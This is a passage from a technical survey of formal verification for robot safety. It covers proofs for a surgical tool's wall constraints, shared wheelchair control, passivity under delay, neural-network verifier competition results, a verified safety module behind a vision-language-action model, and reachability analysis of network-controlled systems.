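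The final theorem covers any number of flat walls in three dimensions, at any position and angle. If the tool starts on the safe side of all of them, it stays there. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. A person had to write the script that guides the prover.

The theorem applies to the design, not to the code that implements it. The model treats the tool as a point and assumes that the force changes linearly within each step. It also replaces the robot's non-linear conversion of force into velocity with a constant factor.

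A remote version could keep the guarantee if the wall software ran on the robot. The proof covers any sequence of forces that fits the model, so a late command or one from a learned component could not move the tool through a wall. If the software ran at the console, the response time would have to include the link delay in both directions.

### Shared control with a model of the operator

The surgical proof needs almost no assumptions about the surgeon because the software can stop the tool by itself. Other requirements, such as reaching a destination without a crash when the operator does some of the steering, depend on the operator's actions.

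*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) uses probabilities to model both the robot's surroundings and its operator. The example is a simulated wheelchair that must cross a room without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner. A Markov decision process describes the room by listing the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each next state. The operator model gives the probability that the person chooses each action in each state. Jansen and colleagues estimated it from recorded commands with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's aims from their choices.

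The software has its own probabilities, and a blending function combines the two:

$$\sigma_{ha}(s)(\alpha) = b(s)\,\sigma_h(s)(\alpha) + (1 - b(s))\,\sigma_a(s)(\alpha).$$

In state $s$, $\sigma_h$ is the operator's probability of choosing action α, $\sigma_a$ is the software's, and $b(s)$ is the operator's weight. This blending rule sets the probability of each action, and the robot then carries out one of them, whereas the rules described earlier average two movements. An optimiser searches for a $\sigma_a$ that makes the blend meet the specification while changing the operator's probabilities as little as possible.

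A small example shows how this limits the operator's weight. There are two decisions, each between a risky and a cautious action, and the probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.21. An operator who chooses at random reaches a bad state with probability 0.25, while always choosing the cautious action gives 0.16. With an operator weight of 0.5, the optimiser finds a blend with a probability of 0.209. Above a weight of 0.582, no blend meets the limit, because even software that is always cautious can't offset the operator's random choices.

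In the wheelchair test, the wheelchair had to reach the exit safely with a probability of at least 0.7. One participant's operator model achieved 0.546, the software alone 0.906, and the blend of the two 0.747. The blend met the requirement but was less safe than the software alone, and the guarantee still allows failure in up to 30% of runs.

The size of the model was a serious constraint, even for a room divided into squares:

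| Grid | Moving obstacles | States | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 2,304 | 14 s |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 3,600 | 24 s |
| 12 × 12 | 1 | 14,400 | 251 s |
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 82,944 | ran out of memory (8 GB) |

These times are for a faster approximate method, because the exact optimisation worked only on very small examples. The approximation still guarantees that the specification holds, but may change the operator's choices more than necessary. The model assumes no communication delay. Including one would require each state to record the commands in transit. With four possible commands, a one-step delay would multiply the number of states by four, and a two-step delay by sixteen.

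The guarantee holds only if the person behaves as the operator model predicts. In the small example, if the operator starts choosing the risky action every time while the software keeps the probabilities computed for a weight of 0.5, the chance of reaching the bad state rises to about 0.26, which exceeds the limit. Jansen and colleagues built each participant's model from runs without assistance, but people may steer differently once the software starts helping. The residual copilot described earlier has the same weakness.

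### Passivity and delay

Control engineers have an older argument about delay, based on energy. In systems that return forces to the operator's hand, a delay can make the robot shake. Suppose the operator presses the remote tool against a stiff surface and then draws back. Because of the delay, the handle still pushes with the earlier, stronger force, so it returns more energy than the operator put in, and the extra energy drives the next oscillation.

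A component is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received plus what it stored at the start:

$$\int_0^t f\,v\,ds \ge -E_0.$$

Here $f$ and $v$ are the force and velocity at the point where energy enters, and $E_0$ is the energy stored at the start. Properly connected passive components form a passive system, so a designer can examine the handle, the link and the robot separately. If the operator's arm and the tissue are also passive, no part of the loop can supply the energy for growing oscillations.

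A delayed link that transmits plain forces and velocities is not passive. The usual remedy is to transmit mixtures of them, called wave variables:

$$u = \frac{f + bv}{\sqrt{2b}}, \qquad w = \frac{f - bv}{\sqrt{2b}}, \qquad fv = \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 - w^2),$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. One end sends $u$, the other returns $w$, and each wave carries energy proportional to its square. With a constant delay, the link's net intake of energy equals the energy of the waves still in transit. This can't be negative, so the link is passive however long the delay is.

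The argument fails if the delay grows, because the receiver has to stretch the signal to fill the extra time. If the delay rises by 50 ms over 100 ms, the receiver gets twice the energy the sender put into that part of the signal. Time-domain passivity control is an additional safeguard that tracks the energy going in and out and adds damping when the balance turns negative. A learned component that adds its own motion can also add energy, so its energy needs to be tracked in the same way.

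A passivity proof does not account for where the wall is. An instrument that moves smoothly into a blood vessel and stops inside it is stable, and the tissue absorbs energy as it enters. Passivity also does not remove the communication delay. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a delay of 50 ms can make a four-legged robot mistime a step on the stairs and fall. A remotely operated robot with force feedback therefore needs a passivity argument to rule out shaking and a separate argument, such as the stopping condition, to rule out collisions.

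### Extending a proof to a learned policy

None of these proofs covers the internal workings of a neural network. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, notes that including a full network usually makes it infeasible to construct a proof that holds for unlimited time. The alternative is to prove that a set of actions is safe and restrict the network to that set.

ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives the necessary checks from the proved model. These are arithmetic formulas with no differential equations to solve, so a robot can evaluate them quickly. A controller monitor checks whether the model allows the proposed action, and a model monitor checks whether the last movement agreed with the model's physics.

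The main part of the instrument's controller monitor is the stopping condition. At 1.5 mm from the wall, it lets the instrument continue at up to 12.3 mm/s if the stopping decision is made on the robot, but only 2.4 mm/s if it is made on the operator's side. The condition doesn't depend on the source of the command, so a VLA could propose it. However, the check has to run on every control cycle. If it ran only when a VLA produced a new plan, every half second, the condition would require 12 mm of clearance at full speed.

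*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes several uses of the controller monitor. Software can replace a forbidden action with one from a simple, trusted fallback controller. Engineers can also analyse the network in advance to search for states in which it would violate the monitor's formula. Safety filters based on control barrier functions also correct commands at run time, but they do so by limiting how fast a measure of safety may fall.

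Another use is Justified Speculative Control, in which the learning algorithm may choose only among permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that this keeps every state it reaches safe during and after training, as long as the model is accurate. If the model monitor finds a mismatch, the algorithm may try any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

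They tested the method on a simulated car following another car, with no remote operator. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting situations in which a crash was avoidable:

| Training method | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

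Using the proof to restrict the controller eliminated the crashes, as expected when the simulator matches the model. But the restricted controller still lost the car ahead in 96% of cases, because the proof covers only collisions, not the task. The learning algorithm was also a simple one that stores a value for every action in every state, which would be impossible with camera images.

### When the model is wrong

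Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". The running example shows how serious the effects of this gap can be. The table gives the instrument's distance from the wall when it stops, after braking from full speed at the calculated point. A negative number means it has gone through the wall.

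| What differs from the model | Operator's side decides (6 mm) | Robot decides (2.2 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Distance estimate is 0.7 mm too high | 0.3 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Brake has half the assumed strength | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Wall approaches at 5 mm/s | −0.5 mm | 0.45 mm |
| Latency is 2.5 times the assumed value | −5 mm | 0.7 mm |

Every error breaks the 1 mm requirement. Moving the decision to the robot helps considerably with latency and a moving wall, but not with a weak brake or a wrong distance. An engineer can add a margin for each error by putting its worst value into the model, although the instrument then has to start slowing down farther from the wall.

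Fulton and Platzer tested the effect of an inaccurate model by shifting the car's position at random, with a probability of 5%. The controller trained for 100,000 steps with Justified Speculative Control crashed from 5 starting situations, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. In a separate comparison, crashes rose from 3 to 41 as the probability of a shift increased from 5% to 50%. Performance declined gradually in this simulation, but the theorem no longer applied, so it placed no limit on the number of crashes.

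A model monitor can reveal some of these errors during operation. It detects a weak brake as soon as the instrument slows less than predicted, but by then the instrument is already braking. Timestamps can reveal excessive latency if the clocks at both ends agree. But a constant error in the distance estimate can go unnoticed, because the monitor uses the same estimate as the controller. If every reading is 0.7 mm too high, the changes between readings still match the model. Detecting this error requires an independent measurement, such as the contact force at the tip, which may be available only after the instrument has touched the wall.

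## Exhaustive analysis of neural networks

Engineers can try to show in advance that a neural network never outputs a forbidden command for any input in a given region, rather than checking its commands while the robot works. This is far easier than a proof for unlimited time because the analysis covers only a single decision, from input to output.

### The query

Suppose a small network on the robot reads the instrument's distance from the wall, $d$, and its speed, $v$, and outputs a velocity command $u$ that is positive towards the wall. At 20 mm/s the instrument has to start braking at 2.2 mm. An engineer might therefore ask whether $u$ is ever positive when $v$ is 20 mm/s and $d$ is between 1 and 2 mm. The general form of this query is

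$$\exists x:\; P(x) \land Q(N(x)).$$

The question is whether any input $x$ in the allowed region $P$ makes the output of the network $N$ fall in the forbidden set $Q$.

A verifier is a program that checks whether any input in a given region makes the network violate a requirement. If it finds such an input, it returns it as a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the violation. If it proves that none exists, the network meets the requirement for every input in the region, which testing could not establish because there are infinitely many. A verifier may also run out of time or return "unknown".

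### Bounds and splits

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, often $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a tiny network with one input and two neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The requirement $y \le 1.5$ holds because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The task is to prove this mechanically, with a method that also works for networks with thousands of neurons.

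The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so each ReLU lies in $[0, 1]$ and their sum in $[0, 2]$. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, this upper limit doesn't prove the property. An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, but interval arithmetic can't rule this out because it bounds each neuron separately.

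Splitting the region at $x = 0$ solves the problem:

- For $x \in [-1, 0]$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second lies in $[0, 1]$, so $y \in [0, 1]$.
- For $x \in [0, 1]$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first lies in $[0, 1]$, so again $y \in [0, 1]$.

Both halves satisfy the requirement, so the whole region does. Branch-and-bound computes bounds for a region and, if they are inconclusive, splits the region and repeats the process on each part. If the requirement were $y \le 0.9$, splitting would never prove it, but trying $x = 1$ would immediately give a counterexample. For this reason, many verifiers search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof.

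Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between sloping lines instead of constants. On $[-1, 1]$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(-x+1)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the requirement without a split. Zonotopes also preserve linear relationships between neurons. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several directions. Neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so their variations can cancel.

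All these bounds are sound because they can only overestimate the set of possible outputs. On their own they are incomplete, so they may fail to prove a true requirement. Branch-and-bound can make verification complete for many networks if it has enough time. In practice it often runs out of time, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers are usually sound but incomplete so that they can handle large networks.

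### The worst case

A ReLU neuron causes difficulty only if its weighted sum can be both negative and positive within the region. Such a neuron is called unstable, and a verifier may have to consider both cases. With $n$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^n$ combinations. Each of the well-known ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons, so it could have up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Most of these never occur, and a good bound can eliminate many others at once.

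No known method avoids this growth for every network, because network verification is NP-complete. Verification is this hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. One such clause is "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can test this clause, since $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second test for each input $x$. It computes $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero.

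A verifier that quickly answered every query could also be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do. This limit concerns the hardest cases, and a particular robot's network may be easier to verify.

### The 2026 competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools from 11 teams. Eight teams entered the previous year and one withdrew, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

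Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for running out of time, and lost 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which gave every benchmark equal weight. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

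| Tool | Place | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59.0%) | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 14 |

An instance counts as solved whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample, and 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 solved instances were counterexamples. One benchmark of small text classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters, also raises the overall percentage somewhat, because it supplies almost a third of the instances and the winner solved all of them. Without that benchmark, the winner's percentage falls to 90.9%.

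The winner combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch-and-bound, as the best tools did the year before. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting. It still solved 46% of the instances, so much of the competition is now easy.

ACAS Xu shows how much verifiers have improved. The first attempts at its 186 instances took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved them all with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

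### Why size alone doesn't measure difficulty

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether the tools could handle it. The table compares the first- and third-placed tools on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
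| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 83.3% |

PyRAT did far better on the largest network than on the smallest, partly because of the size of the input regions. In the VGGNet16 instances, PyRAT checks whether small changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, can change its label. In a small region most neurons probably stay on one side of zero, so there is little to split. In the tiny network above, for example, neither neuron is unstable for $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and even interval arithmetic gives the exact answer. In the drone benchmark, PyRAT has to check over large sets of states whether a quantity that measures how far the drone is from settling always decreases.

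The number of unstable neurons affects how hard a network is to verify, independently of the region. Relusplitter, a 2026 benchmark, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function, and so satisfies the same requirements, but has more unstable neurons and is harder to verify.

The type of calculation matters too. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and VLAs, use a mechanism called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Bounds on such products are looser than bounds on weighted sums, which is probably why the vision transformers were harder to verify than image classifiers with 30 to 50 times as many parameters.

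The way a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method intended to make verification easier, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the wider of two networks trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, 14.3% of the queries timed out. For the network trained to tolerate 8/255, only 1.3% did, although each query covered a larger region. However, the second network classified 57.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 85.4% for the first. A robot's designer may face the same choice between a network that performs well and one that is easier to verify.

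### From benchmarks to a VLA

The vision transformers are the competition's most similar networks to a VLA, but OpenVLA, with its 7 billion parameters, is about 90,000 times the size of the larger one. The benchmark also used simplified transformers to make verification possible, with only two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. However, the benchmark excluded images that a basic method could already verify, so 61.5% underestimates the tools' success on ordinary images.

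The properties these tools check are also much narrower than those that matter for a robot. One benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns camera movement on indoor robots. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A real robot's camera moves much farther than that between two frames. A surgeon needs to know how the robot will act whenever tissue lies 2 mm ahead of the instrument, rather than whether tiny changes to one endoscope image alter its action. Nobody can describe the set of all images showing tissue at that distance by giving limits for each pixel.

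One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. A benchmark on aircraft taxiing connects a generator to a controller that steers from camera images. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The analysis covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include glare or dirt on the lens.

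A VLA also takes a verbal instruction, and there are too many possible instructions to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that only runs the model may, in the worst case, have to try every sequence of words up to the permitted length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{45}$ sequences of length ten. Methods that analyse the network's internal calculations can avoid trying every sequence, but they need a compact mathematical description of the permitted sentences.

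Partial results exist for larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds cover the attention calculations in single early layers but not the model's output, so bounds of this kind don't limit what a robot would do.

Verification tools can analyse perception networks of moderate size, but the results can be discouraging. For three traffic-sign recognition networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any instance robust. A remotely driven car that relies on such a network needs some other protection against misread signs.

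### Who checks the verifier

The organisers can easily confirm a counterexample, but not a claimed proof. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner managed 123 and the next tool 111. ACT received no penalty, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. It is therefore unclear from the scores whether ACT's result is a breakthrough or an error.

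Some benchmarks test the verification tools themselves. One encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, and another hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The winning tool's only incorrect result was on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Tools are penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs. A last-minute bug in one tool, Agate, spoiled its counterexamples and contributed to 955 penalties.

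The tools' positive answers also differ in strength. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the developer of SobolBox describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound. A safety case therefore has to name both the tool and the method that produced a result.

The question is more pressing for Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second without an incorrect result, but that doesn't show that the code is free of errors. Requiring each tool to output a proof, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, would be more convincing. A small, separate program could check the proof, so it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

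### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one on the robot. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. As a result, the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two processors or with two versions of a software library.

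The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original requirement while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and both contradictory answers would count as correct.

Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers then run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output is exactly in the forbidden set, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but its answer can't count against a claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the result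 in a borderline case could still change with the software or processor.

An error in the sixth decimal place hardly matters in a velocity command, but it can matter when a network chooses between actions by scoring them. If "turn" scores 0.500001 and "forward" scores 0.500000, a rounding error can reverse the decision and send the robot forward. An engineer can guard against this by proving that the safe action outscores the others by more than the largest possible rounding error. The verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations, because a bound rounded in the wrong direction is no longer sound. PyRAT's developers say that it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

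### Verifying a small network behind a large one

The competition's tools do well on small networks with few inputs, even over large input regions. In one benchmark, the tools check safety requirements across the entire permitted state space of simple control tasks. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three tools solved all 12 instances.

This suggests handling the size of VLAs differently, by keeping the large model out of the proof. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a design that divides the robot's software in two. The large part, the controller, processes the camera images and the instruction, then passes on a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small part, the safety module, has two layers of 32 neurons. It receives these numbers together with readings from simple sensors, and it alone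 chooses the action.

In one version, the controller is SmolVLA, whose underlying model has about 256 million parameters. The safety module has only about 2,000. Its 27 inputs are the 16 numbers in SmolVLA's summary and 11 distances from a laser scanner, and it chooses between turning left, turning right and moving forward.

The specification is a set of rules that forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings. One rule forbids moving forward when the three central laser distances are 0.2 m or less. The analysis covers every possible value of the summary, so any rule it proves holds no matter what the large model has misunderstood. The proofs in the previous section also allowed the operator's command to take any value.

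Corsi and colleagues analysed the safety module with an extended version of ε-ProVe, a tool that divides the input domain into boxes and certifies those in which the module appears to follow the rules. In their method, called verification-guided shielding, the robot carries out the module's action unchanged if the current input lies in a certified box. Otherwise, software called a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

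Four versions were tested in simulation, without a remote operator. The playground is a simple two-dimensional game, the indoor versions steer a wheeled robot, and the outdoor version steers a four-legged one.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
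| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and has to run only once. No comparable analysis is possible for SmolVLA as a whole, so the division achieves its main purpose.

The shield eliminated violations in the tests, but it lowered the VLA version's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. It did so while replacing only 1.13% of that version's actions, even though that version had the larger certified share of the two indoor systems. A large certified share therefore doesn't guarantee that the shield will rarely interfere. Corsi and colleagues explain that the number of interventions also depends on how often the robot enters uncertified regions and what it tries to do there. They don't explain why so few replacements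 reduced success so much. The replacement actions may have left the robot stuck until time ran out.

### What the certificate means

FEARL's certificate is probabilistic. ε-ProVe works from sampled points, 3,500 at a time in the simulated tasks, instead of calculating bounds that cover every point. The claimed guarantee is a probability of at least 99.99% that no more than 0.5% of the certified volume violates the rules. ε-ProVe is not sound by the definition used for the other methods here, because it may certify some unsafe inputs. The shield wouldn't catch these inputs, because it doesn't check actions in certified boxes.

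A share of the volume is also different from a share of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove the following bound on the rate of violations:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho\, \bar{d}\, \mu.$$

Here $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share, and $\bar{d}$ measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate in one part of the input domain. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, $\bar{d}$ would be 1 and the bound for the VLA version would be 0.46%, but real robots don't visit inputs evenly. If each of the 27 inputs stayed within half of its range, the robot would visit at most one part in $2^{27}$ of the domain. Then $\bar{d}$ would be at least 134 million, and the bound would far exceed 100%. The evidence that the robot rarely breaks the rules therefore comes mainly from the test runs.

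A simpler alternative would be to let the shield check every action. Corsi and colleagues reasonably argue that this can be slow when a robot has a continuous range of actions and many constraints, and that with a certificate, engineers know in advance where the shield might be needed. But their own experiments have only three or four actions and at most ten rules, so checking all of them at every step would take little computation and would remove the sampling error.

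The rules also have gaps. Read literally, the forward rule applies only when all three central distances are short, so a thin table leg that reflects a single laser beam doesn't trigger it. If obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the rules forbid all three actions, and the indoor robot has no action for standing still, so no safety module could satisfy them.

### The hardware test and its limits

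The team also ran a version of the indoor system on a physical robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of the inputs, with fewer sampled points and a lower confidence of 97.6%. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided. Without it, the success rate was the same but the robot collided in 27.8% of runs, or five of 18. The shield seems to have turned collisions into harmless failures, though 18 runs are too few to show that collisions are rare.

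During one run, the tracking system reported a wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the safety module relied on the laser scanner instead. This is an advantage of a separate safety sensor, but it also makes obstacle avoidance depend entirely on that sensor. When the laser receives no valid reading in some direction, the software enters the maximum distance of 3 m, so a surface that returns no signal is treated as open space. The software also averages up to five scans taken at about 10 per second, which makes the readings about 0.2 s old on average. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s, an obstacle ahead would be about 5 cm closer than the reading indicates.

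FEARL covers only hazards that simple sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes requirements such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table. In surgery, a learned depth estimate could supply the distance to a blood vessel, but the certificate would then hold only if that estimate was right. The rules also restrict single actions, so determining whether a sequence of permitted actions keeps the robot clear of obstacles requires analyzing the network together with how the robot moves.

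Remote operation is untested, but the design could support it. The operator's command could be part of the summary, so the analysis would also cover late and corrupted commands. The safety module would have to run on the robot, because if it ran at the operator's station with a latency of 200 ms, the indoor robot could travel another 5 cm before a decision took effect, a quarter of the 0.2 m distance at which the rules apply. An operator's stop command would need its own input and rule, and the robot would need an action for standing still.

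## Exhaustive analysis of network and robot together

A network can pass a check on its outputs even though the robot it controls violates a safety requirement. The query in the previous section checked whether the network ever commands motion towards the wall when the instrument moves at 20 mm/s and is 1 to 2 mm away. Suppose the network passes because it starts braking at exactly 2 mm. With a latency of 10 ms and a braking distance of 1 mm, the instrument stops 0.8 mm from the wall, which violates the 1 mm requirement. A network can also fail the check although the robot is safe, if it gives dangerous commands only for combinations of distance and speed that the robot never reaches.

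The reachable set contains all the states the robot can get to from given starting states and inputs. To compute it, an engineer has to analyse the network together with the robot's equations of motion.

### One control period at a time

The network reads the robot's state at fixed intervals, called control periods, and the robot holds each command until the next one. The analysis goes through the same cycle:

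1. Enclose all the states the robot may be in at the start of the period, for example in a box.
2. Enclose all the commands the network can output for those states, using bound propagation.
3. Enclose every path the robot can follow during the period from any of those states under any of those commands.
4. Take the states at the end of the period as the starting point for the next one.

In symbols, with $N$ for the network, $f$ for the equations of motion and $\delta$ for the control period,

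$$\hat U_k \supseteq N(\hat X_k), \qquad \hat X_{k+1} \supseteq \{x(\delta) : x(0) \in \hat X_k,\ x' = f(x,u),\ u \in \hat U_k\}.$$

The third step covers whole paths because the robot could hit something between two decisions. Many tools do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial that approximates the motion plus an interval that bounds the error (Shen and Chou, 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*).

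If no enclosure touches the forbidden region, the robot stays safe throughout the analysed period, whichever state in the box it starts from. If one does, the result is undecided, because the enclosure may include states the robot can't reach. The calculation can also run backwards from the forbidden states. Manganaris and colleagues point out that this identifies the states from which safety is guaranteed, whereas a forward calculation suits a given worst-case starting set.

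### How the error grows

Suppose a network moves the instrument towards the wall at $5(d-1)$ mm/s, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in mm. The speed is 20 mm/s at 5 mm and zero at the 1 mm limit. The network updates the speed every 0.1 s, and for simplicity we assume the instrument adopts each new speed at once. In each period the instrument covers half of the remaining distance to the limit, so it never crosses it.

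A simple analysis fails to prove this. For starting distances of 4 to 5 mm, the network's commands range from 15 to 20 mm/s, so the instrument moves 1.5 to 2 mm. The analysis has to allow for the longest movement from the nearest start, which leaves 2 mm, and the shortest movement from the farthest start, which leaves 3.5 mm.

| After | True distances | Computed enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 to 5 mm | 4 to 5 mm |
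| 0.1 s | 2.5 to 3 mm | 2 to 3.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 1.75 to 2 mm | 0.75 to 3 mm |

With each step, the true range halves but the enclosure becomes 50% wider. After two steps, the enclosure extends past the limit and causes a false alarm. This happens because the enclosure combines the nearest starting point with the fastest command, which the network outputs only at the farthest starting point.

Splitting the starting range helps for a while. If the analysis treats 4 to 4.5 mm and 4.5 to 5 mm separately, both enclosures stay above 1 mm for two steps, but they cross it on the third. Splitting also requires a lot of computation for robots with many state variables, since halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

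A better remedy is to keep the relationship between distance and command. If the analysis records the next distance as $0.5d + 0.5$, the result in this example is exact. Real networks are nonlinear, so some error remains and carries over from each step to the next. Analysing several steps together preserves more of these relationships but takes more computation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a solver that keeps them across time steps, but still describes scalability as the central obstacle.

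### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" that compares verification tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the category on neural-network controllers, in which four tools were run on 12 benchmarks on the same server. Each benchmark consists of equations of motion, one or more trained networks, a set of starting states and a requirement. The robots and vehicles exist only as equations, and none has a communication link.

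CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved 14 of 23 instances safe, one of them only for a reduced starting set. It found violations in seven and did not resolve the other two. The table shows benchmarks on which the tools differed or had difficulty. A dash means the tool's developers reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
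| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violation |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
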